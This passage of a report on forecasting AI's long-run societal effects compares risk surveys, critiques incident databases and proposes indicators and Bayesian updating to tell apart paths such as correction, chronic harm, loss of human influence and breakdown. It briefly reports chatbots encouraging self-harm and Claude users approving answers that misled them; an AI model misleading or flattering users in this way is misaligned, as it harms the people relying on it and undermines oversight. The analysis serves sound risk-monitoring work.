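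In a forecast relevant to correction, experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The suspension didn't count as such a restriction because the company had already released the models.

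### Sixteen per cent or eighty-five

The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed in late 2025 seem far more worried. The study used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. It covered 24 areas of AI risk, such as discrimination, false information and cyberattacks. For each area they knew well, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Assuming no new measures to reduce risk, they gave catastrophe an average probability of at least 10% in 18 of the 24 areas over the next five years.

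If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and none affected the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring a high chance of at least one catastrophe from their results, because they didn't ask about joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. The gap between 85% and the panel's 16% shows how much such details matter.

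Overlap between the areas probably explains most of the gap. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". "Competitive dynamics" is more of a cause than a separate disaster, because a race between companies causes harm by leading to something else, such as an unsafe product. Dangerous capabilities had the highest average of any area, at 21.5%. If every other catastrophe happened only alongside that one, the chance of at least one would also be 21.5%, not far from the panel's 16%.

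Partial overlap gives a figure in between. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the next five years go badly, in which case each of the 18 catastrophes has a 46% chance. If they go well, each has a 1% chance. Each catastrophe still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one falls from 85% to about 33%.

The definitions also differ, but only some of the differences could explain the gap. Both surveys use a threshold of $100 billion, but the Delphi study requires more than a million deaths where the panel requires 50. On deaths alone, the Delphi probabilities should therefore be lower. They may be higher because the study also counts damage that has no price, such as a global collapse of democracy, and doesn't require a single event. Gradual harm could therefore meet the Delphi threshold without ever meeting the panel's. For example, Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses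 from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. If annual losses stayed at the $25 billion that the panel expected for 2026 under slow progress, they would total $125 billion in five years. AI would account for only some of that, and nobody knows how many Delphi participants added up losses in this way.

The Delphi scale has a higher threshold for calling some kinds of breakdown catastrophic. MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study with the University of Queensland, publishes a version that places "regional to national infrastructure collapse" one level below catastrophic. A breakdown confined to one country might therefore not have counted toward the 10% figures.

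The choice of participants probably also raised the Delphi figures. Some experts had volunteered, and all rated only areas in which they claimed expertise, where they may be unusually worried. Earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. But this can't be the whole explanation, because superforecasters in the panel's survey thought a major AI event more likely than the experts did.

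How each survey combined its answers may matter more. The Delphi study reports means and the panel reports medians. If five experts answer 2%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 40%, their median is 3% but their mean is 10.4%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophe was, and when that happens, a few very high answers can pull the mean well above the median.

Different assumptions about future safety work explain less than one might expect. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to assume practical, cost-effective measures against the risks, the experts still put the probability of catastrophe at 11% or 12% in five areas and at least 5% in the rest. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 80%.

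Neither survey gives odds for the four paths. Nobody can calculate them from the answers either, because an event with 50 deaths could persuade governments to correct old harms or be an early failure on the way to breakdown. Some of the panel's forecasters expected such warning events to bring protective rules before anything worse happened. Chronic harm is the hardest path to find in these forecasts, because a country could follow it for all twenty years without an event that meets the panel's threshold.

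## Indicators that tell the paths apart

An indicator is an observable event, or a value in a data series, that is more likely on one path than on another. For example, a city's hospitals are more likely to find that they can't run for a day without their AI software in a country that is losing influence over its AI systems than in one that is correcting their harms. Forecasters measure this difference with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation on one path divided by its probability on another. A ratio of 5 is strong evidence for the first path, while a ratio of 1 doesn't favor either.

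### What makes an indicator useful

A useful indicator differs between the paths early enough for people to act. The share of firms that use AI is among the worst indicators, even though it is among the best-measured series on the subject, because it will probably rise on all four paths. A count of caseworkers who retire and are not replaced is more useful, because it could reveal a loss of influence years before a minister tries and fails to withdraw a benefits program.

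A figure is also more useful if somebody publishes it regularly and keeps its definition fixed. Australia's royal commission produced an excellent account of Robodebt, but only once, and years after the damage. The US Census Bureau publishes its AI survey every two weeks, but it changed the question twice within a year. The people whose work the figure reflects should also not be able to improve it without improving what it measures.

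Probably no series meets all of these conditions. Data on labour's share of US output go back to 1947, and no single company can manipulate them, but the share changes slowly and for many reasons besides AI. The rate of harmful chatbot conversations measures harm much more directly and could change within months. However, only the companies hold the conversations, and the best published figure covers one week at one company. A forecaster will do better with several series that have different faults than with any one of them.

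### Why counts of incidents mislead

The AI Incident Database, a public collection that volunteers build mainly from news stories, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. This 55% increase in recorded incidents may not reflect a similar increase in harm. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that a raw count combines how much people use AI, how often that use causes harm, and how often people report the harm.

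The published count is roughly the amount of use multiplied by the harm per use and by the share of harms that journalists report. A 55% rise in the count could therefore occur whether harm per use fell or rose. If use grew by 40% and journalists reported a 30% larger share of the harms, harm per use would have fallen by 15%, because 1.55 ÷ (1.4 × 1.3) is 0.85. If use grew by the same amount but journalists reported a 30% smaller share, harm per use would have risen by 58%.

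The share of AI failures that gets reported could have risen or fallen. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found that articles about AI risk rose from 0.31% of *The Wall Street Journal*'s output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. Reporters who look for AI failures will find more of them, but failures stop being news once they are common. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which compares incidents with usage for insurers, suggests that growing underreporting probably outweighs the extra attention.

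The database can also influence the news it is built from. In early 2026 it published a blog post claiming that deepfake fraud had become a default business model, and four days later *The Guardian* ran the headline "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds" (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*).

Even a single incident in the database can represent one case or thousands. Mengesha and colleagues searched the database for cases in which a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person's suicide, and twelve for 2025, which they estimated represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nine of the twelve described individual people or safety tests, so almost all of those cases must come from the other three, which were summaries.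 One of the summaries was based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The increase is sixfold if we count entries and at least 5,000-fold if we count cases, but neither figure measures how much more dangerous chatbots became.

Slow harms hardly appear in incident databases. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produces a reportable event. It also notes that a single product can generate many entries. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compared 1,901 incidents with the risks companies disclose to US investors, warns that the databases over-represent large companies from the English-speaking world.

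### News-based records and mandatory reports

A second public record, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, also draws on news stories but gathers far more of them. It added 435 entries in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months, according to ComplexDiscovery. At that average rate, it would add about ten times as many entries in a year as the AI Incident Database did in 2025.

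One reason is that the monitor includes hazards (potential dangers) as well as harms that have occurred. For example, an entry from September 2026 reports that China's minister of state security had warned about AI. A forecaster who used the total to measure harm would be counting such warnings as harm.

The OECD also publishes incidents as a share of all AI news, and says this share has fallen. Dividing by the amount of news removes some of the effect of growing attention to AI. But the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about AI companies' profits while the number of people harmed stayed the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) has a similar limit. It sorts the stories into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage, so one theme's share can fall just because reporters have switched to another.

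Mandatory reports should be better, because companies have to file them whether or not a journalist is interested. They could also be much more detailed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) contrasts the brief public descriptions in existing databases with the draft European rules of the time, which called for the chain of events and a root-cause analysis.

So far these laws cover very little. The EU's AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, but Mengesha and colleagues found that the reports go to different authorities, that no authority has to combine or publish them, and that the definition of "serious" leaves out many harms most people would include. The EU has also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, so many of the reports will probably start late. California's law, and New York's from 2027, cover only a handful of developers, and only catastrophic harm, security breaches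 and loss of control. Neither law requires the reports to be published. As of May 2026, no other jurisdiction required reports specifically about AI incidents.

For now, the news-based databases are useful for finding examples but poor for measuring trends. If mandatory reports start being published in the 2030s, recorded incidents will probably jump, and people may mistake that for a jump in harm.

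### Incidents per unit of use

Epidemiologists divide the number of cases by the number of people exposed, and the same method can work for AI. For example, companies that test driverless cars on California's public roads must report their collisions and the miles the cars drive themselves, so anyone can calculate collisions per million miles. If collisions double while miles triple, the rate falls by a third.

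Abraham and colleagues checked how much one could learn from news reports alone. Between July 2014 and February 2025, the AI Incident Database had 75 driverless-car incidents, described in 565 news reports. More than half of the months had no incidents, and the average reporting delay was 170 days. They corrected the counts for delay, miles driven and media attention, but concluded that statistical models could not determine the level of risk without expert judgement.

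Most AI products have no measure of use comparable to miles driven. To estimate how many people could make deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to count the stars that programmers had given eight popular deepfake projects on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They acknowledge that this is a rough measure.

The choice of denominator also matters. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and 76,000 of them do serious harm. If people then start asking it for another 100 million recipes a day, the rate halves, though nobody is any safer. Mengesha and colleagues avoid this with a template for counting harmful events over a given period among a given group exposed in a given way. Their denominator was conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm, so recipe requests don't affect it.

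If harm per use halves while use triples, total harm rises by 50%, so a falling rate doesn't necessarily put a country on the correction path. Mengesha and colleagues classify this combination of growing exposure and falling rates as "mitigating" and recommend continued monitoring. They also decline to classify a trend when the uncertainty is larger than the change, which would exclude many trends that people now cite.

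### Twelve series and their readings in 2031

The table below uses series from earlier sections, and its last four columns give the reading to expect in 2031 in a country that will be on each path in 2046. **These readings are all this report's own judgement**, and nobody has tested them. The bounds for cybercrime use forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median expert expected reported losses in 2031 of $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The forecasters did not link those figures to the four paths.

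| Indicator | Publisher | Latest value | Correction | Chronic harm | Loss of influence | Breakdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations with severe potential to distort beliefs | Sharma and colleagues | 0.076% (December 2025) | Below 0.03% | 0.05–0.15% | 0.03–0.1% | 0.05–0.15% |
| AI answers about news with a major inaccuracy | European Broadcasting Union | 20% (2025) | Below 5% | 8–20% | Below 5% | 8–20% |
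| How much users value political posts in a ranked feed, compared with a chronological one | Milli and colleagues | −0.18 SD (2023) | −0.05 SD or higher | −0.3 to −0.1 SD | −0.3 to −0.1 SD | −0.3 to −0.1 SD |
| Private Medicare refusals appealed; appeals that succeed | KFF | 11.7%; 81.7% (2023) | Above 20%; below 60% | 8–15%; above 70% | Below 5%; below 60% | 8–15%; above 70% |
| New York City employers with a published bias audit | Wright and colleagues | 18 of 391 (2024) | Over half | Below 15% | 15–50% | Below 15% |
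| Docket entries in the first 180 days of a self-represented US federal case | Shah and Levy | 23.3 (mid-2025) | Below 20 | 23–30 | Below 20 | Above 30 |
| Fall in adenoma detection without AI, after doctors have used it | Budzyń and colleagues | 6 points (2022) | Below 2 points | 2–6 points | Above 6 points, or no days without AI | Above 6 points, or no days without AI |
| Businesses that changed AI supplier in the past year | Menlo Ventures | 11% (2025) | Above 20% | 8–15% | Below 5% | Below 8% |
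| Labour's share of US nonfarm business output | Bureau of Labor Statistics | 53.8% (third quarter of 2025) | Above 52% | 51–54% | Below 50% | 50–54% |
| Reported losses from cyber-enabled crime | FBI | Nearly $21 billion (2025) | Below $46 billion | $46–70 billion | $46–70 billion | Above $70 billion |
| AI-using small-business owners with no policy on employee use | Goldman Sachs | 74% (August 2026) | Below 40% | 50–75% | 40–60% | Above 60% |
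| US firms that used AI in the past two weeks | Census Bureau | 24.2% (autumn 2026) | 35–50% | 35–50% | 35–50% | 35–50% |

The Census row can't distinguish between the paths. It is there because other series need a measure of use as their denominator.

Correction and loss of influence are the easiest paths to confuse, because AI may work well on both. Accurate news answers are a good sign but fit either path. The rows on appeals, doctors' unaided skill and changes of supplier are more useful here, because they help show whether people can still refuse or replace a system. An appeal success rate below 60% points to correction if appeals have become more common, and to loss of influence if they have become rarer.

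Six of the twelve values come from one-off studies on chatbots, news answers, feeds, bias audits, court dockets and colonoscopy. These rows will be useful in 2031 only if somebody repeats the studies, and they include most of the rows closest to the slow harms. Governments already publish the Census, labour and cybercrime figures on a schedule. The cybercrime figure is a total rather than a rate, and it depends on victims contacting the FBI.

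### Updating the odds

Suppose a forecaster starts with these probabilities for her country's path in 2046: 30% for correction, 45% for chronic harm, 17% for loss of influence and 8% for breakdown. The numbers are only for illustration. By 2031, a reliable data series shows that severe incidents per unit of use have halved. She judges that the chance of seeing this was 60% on the correction path, 30% on chronic harm, 20% on loss of influence and 10% on breakdown.

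To update, she multiplies each path's starting probability by the chance of the observation on that path. She then divides each product by the sum of all the products, so that the new probabilities add up to 100%.

| Path | Starting probability | Chance of the observation | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.180 | 50% |
| Chronic harm | 0.45 | 0.3 | 0.135 | 38% |
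| Loss of influence | 0.17 | 0.2 | 0.034 | 10% |
| Breakdown | 0.08 | 0.1 | 0.008 | 2% |
| Sum | 1.00 | | 0.357 | 100% |

Correction is now the most likely path, by a modest margin. The observation was twice as likely under correction as under chronic harm, which raises the odds of correction relative to chronic harm from 2:3 to 4:3.

The sum, 0.357, is the probability she should have assigned beforehand to the rate halving. If it had not halved, her probability of correction would have dropped to 19% and her probability of breakdown would have risen to 11%. A forecaster is really using the indicator only if she would lower her estimate after bad news as well as raise it after good news.

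Suppose a second organisation publishes a series that also shows severe incidents halving. If she multiplies by the same four chances again, the probability of correction rises to 69%. She would be wrong to do this if both organisations took their incidents from the same newspapers and divided them by the same estimate of use, because the second series would repeat the first.

She needs the chance of the second result on each path, given that she has already seen the first. If the second series always follows the first, that chance is 1 on every path and her estimate for the correction path stays at 50%. If the second series instead includes a few independent sources, the chance might be 0.95 on the correction path and 0.9 on the others, and her estimate would rise only to 52%.

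These chances are guesses, and the one for breakdown is the least reliable. If the chance of seeing the rate halve on the way to a breakdown were 0.3 rather than 0.1, the probability of breakdown would be about 6%, nearly three times as high. She should therefore write down her estimates before the data arrive and check how much the result changes when she varies them.

### Questions that somebody can settle

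Forecasters can learn from a prediction only if everyone later agrees on whether it came true. "Will AI have seriously weakened American institutions by 2031?" is a bad question because two people could agree on all the facts in 2031 and still answer it differently.

A better question is "In the first analysis KFF publishes of private Medicare plans in 2030, will patients or their doctors have appealed fewer than 5% of refused requests?" The question should be void if KFF publishes no such analysis by the end of 2032. This version specifies a publisher, a number and a deadline. It also specifies the first published figure, because later revisions could change the answer. The AI Incident Database, for example, keeps adding incidents to past years, as Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns, so a forecast based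 on its counts could be right in March and wrong in June.

The answer to the KFF question could still be misleading. Appeals might drop below 5% because insurers had stopped refusing valid requests, which would be good news. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) had question writers look for such cases in advance by imagining how the answer could be yes without the event they cared about, or no despite it. The writers also adjusted thresholds so that neither answer was almost certain.

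One of their questions concerns people losing basic rights to automated administration. It resolves as yes if, by 2030, AI systems in some country do any of the following:

- freeze assets affecting at least 1% of the population or 0.5% of GDP for more than a year
- prevent at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election
- restrict the movement of more than 3% of residents for at least three months
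- limit internet access for more than 10% of the population for at least three months
- legally restrict more than 5% of citizens' access to certain housing or jobs for at least a year

These thresholds are clear enough to settle most disputes, but they are hard for slow harm to meet. Robodebt affected at least 400,000 people, more than 1% of Australians. The scheme would probably not have counted even if an AI system had run it, because it demanded money from people rather than freezing their assets. A precise question can exclude the event that people had in mind, so forecasters should ask several questions about the same concern.

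### From an early sign to a late outcome

Nobody can check a forecast about 2046 until then, but a conditional question makes it more useful by linking it to something people can observe sooner. Besides estimating how likely loss of influence is overall, forecasters estimate how likely it would be if a particular early sign appeared and if it did not.

For example, our forecaster gives loss of influence a 17% chance. She thinks there is a 20% chance that fewer than 5% of Medicare refusals will lead to an appeal in 2030, and that this would raise the chance of loss of influence to 40%. If 5% or more lead to an appeal, her estimate must then be 11.25%, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 11.25% = 17%. If she had said 17% for that case too, her forecasts would be inconsistent.

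She can use the same numbers to work out how much the question is worth asking. There is a 20% chance that her estimate will move by 23 points and an 80% chance that it will move by about 6, so she can expect an average change of about 9 points. By contrast, a spectacular event that would raise her estimate to 90%, but has only a one-in-1,000 chance of happening, has an average effect of about 0.15 points. Forecasters call this expected change the value of information, although they have several formulas for it.

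McCaslin and colleagues, at the Forecasting Research Institute, used this idea to find better questions about AI. They asked 21 experts and three superforecasters which events would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. Each interview produced a conditional tree, a diagram of early events with the probability of the final outcome after each one. The team turned the answers into 75 questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how much it would change their extinction estimate.

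The questions that would resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions on existing forecasting platforms. But even the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, would be expected to remove only 6.34% of the superforecasters' uncertainty about extinction. The question about automated administration would be expected to remove 3.55%, and the highest-scoring popular question 0.28%.

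These figures are preliminary because they come from only eight forecasters, and some estimates took a minute or less. Most of the experts were very worried about AI and most of the superforecasters were not, so differences between the groups could reflect their opinions rather than their skill. The final outcome was extinction, so although the method should work for slow failure too, somebody would have to repeat the interviews with an outcome such as "most essential services would need more than five years to replace a harmful AI system". Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of the questions to the public. Once the earliest ones resolve, researchers can check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they said they would.

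### Good news on a bad path

Economic growth and user satisfaction, which governments watch closely, could both remain high while people lost influence. If the chance of strong growth by 2031 were 0.5 on the correction path and 0.6 on the loss-of-influence path, strong growth would be slight evidence for the loss-of-influence path.

Satisfaction is also a weak indicator because people don't complain about harm they haven't noticed, as with the Claude users who approved of answers that misled them. A satisfaction survey therefore needs a second measure that doesn't depend on users noticing the harm, such as a blind recheck of refused claims.

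Growth is also more informative when read alongside labour's share of income. If output grows and labour's share holds steady, workers are still gaining from the growth. If output rises by 20% while labour's share falls from 54% to 45%, total labour income stays the same (1.2 × 45 = 54) and workers receive none of the gain.

### Little warning of a breakdown

Some changes that make a country fragile also improve its day-to-day performance figures. If five hospitals close their manual records offices and move to the same reliable supplier, they will have fewer errors each month but a much larger failure when that supplier goes down.

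Records of small outages may give some warning of a disaster. In the earlier cascade formula, the average number of services affected by an outage is 1 ÷ (1 − r), where r is the average number of further services that each failure brings down, so an operator can estimate r from these records. If the average outage grows from two services to four, r has risen from 0.5 to 0.75, even if no outage has yet been a disaster.

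This estimate is fragile too. Suppose nine outages affect one service each and a tenth affects eleven. The average is two, so r is 0.5. Without the tenth outage, the average would be one and r would be zero. Several quiet years may therefore mean the system is robust, or only that a rare large cascade has not happened yet.

Deliberate tests reveal fragility more reliably than waiting for failures. A payments regulator could ask banks to disconnect from their main AI supplier for a weekend and report how many services kept working and how long the others took to recover. If recovery took two hours in 2028 and two days in 2031, that would be strong evidence of growing fragility, even if ordinary faults had become less frequent. The tests would annoy customers and cost money. Some would also have to be unannounced, because banks could prepare for a known date.

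### When people start aiming at the indicator

Goodhart's law applies to all of these indicators if rewards or fines depend on them. An insurer that wanted to report fewer successful appeals could settle strong cases by telephone before they became formal appeals. An AI company that wanted to report fewer harmful conversations could look for them less carefully. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* identifies a similar bias in the harms that companies disclose. The figures depend on how much each company invests in detection, so the most conscientious company may appear to have the most dangerous product.

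Regulators could reduce the problem by using one set of indicators to enforce rules and another to judge which path the country is on. An outside body could choose the second set in advance, collect the data itself and attach no penalties to the results. But regulators will want the best indicators for enforcement, and they can't keep the second set secret for long without losing public trust in it.

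Companies can also stop publishing data. Shadow AI Watch, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which measures how much AI developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40. Companies are more likely to withdraw embarrassing figures than flattering ones, so when a series ends without explanation, a forecaster should treat that as weak evidence of a worse path rather than drop the series.

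### Measuring resilience

Most of the indicators above measure harm or dependence. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to measure how well a country could withstand harm from AI. It divides this into vulnerability (conditions that make harm more likely or worse), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (policies that reduce the danger over the longer term). It uses measurable proxies for each, such as the number of programmers on GitHub for the supply of cybersecurity workers.

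Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data on cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They found practical weaknesses, such as problems with stockpiles for health emergencies and the lack of a requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA. But they did not calculate an overall score, and they say that without a baseline they could not tell whether Australia was resilient enough.

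Their results also show how much the choice of data matters. One international index put Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of Australian government bodies met the required security practices in 2024. The Global Health Security Index ranked the country's healthcare capacity fifth in the world, though Australia had 2.5 hospital beds per 1,000 people, compared with an OECD average of 4.6. The 2019 edition of that index ranked the United States and Britain as the two best-prepared countries, and both then had high death rates from COVID-19.

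The framework is useful as a checklist, but it can't yet distinguish between the four paths because it describes a single moment and leaves out most of the slow harms. Gandhi and colleagues suggest adding chronic over-reliance on AI and the loss of skills, which would bring it much closer to showing whether people can still withdraw a system. Simons and colleagues have since adapted the framework to companies. They treat the wide reach of a company's agents as adding to vulnerability, and tools that let users detect and recover from failures as contributing to coping.

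The framework could become an indicator only if several countries took the same measurements every year, including at least one result from a live test. The live test matters because a count of programmers does not show whether a country's hospitals could treat patients for a week with the AI software turned off.
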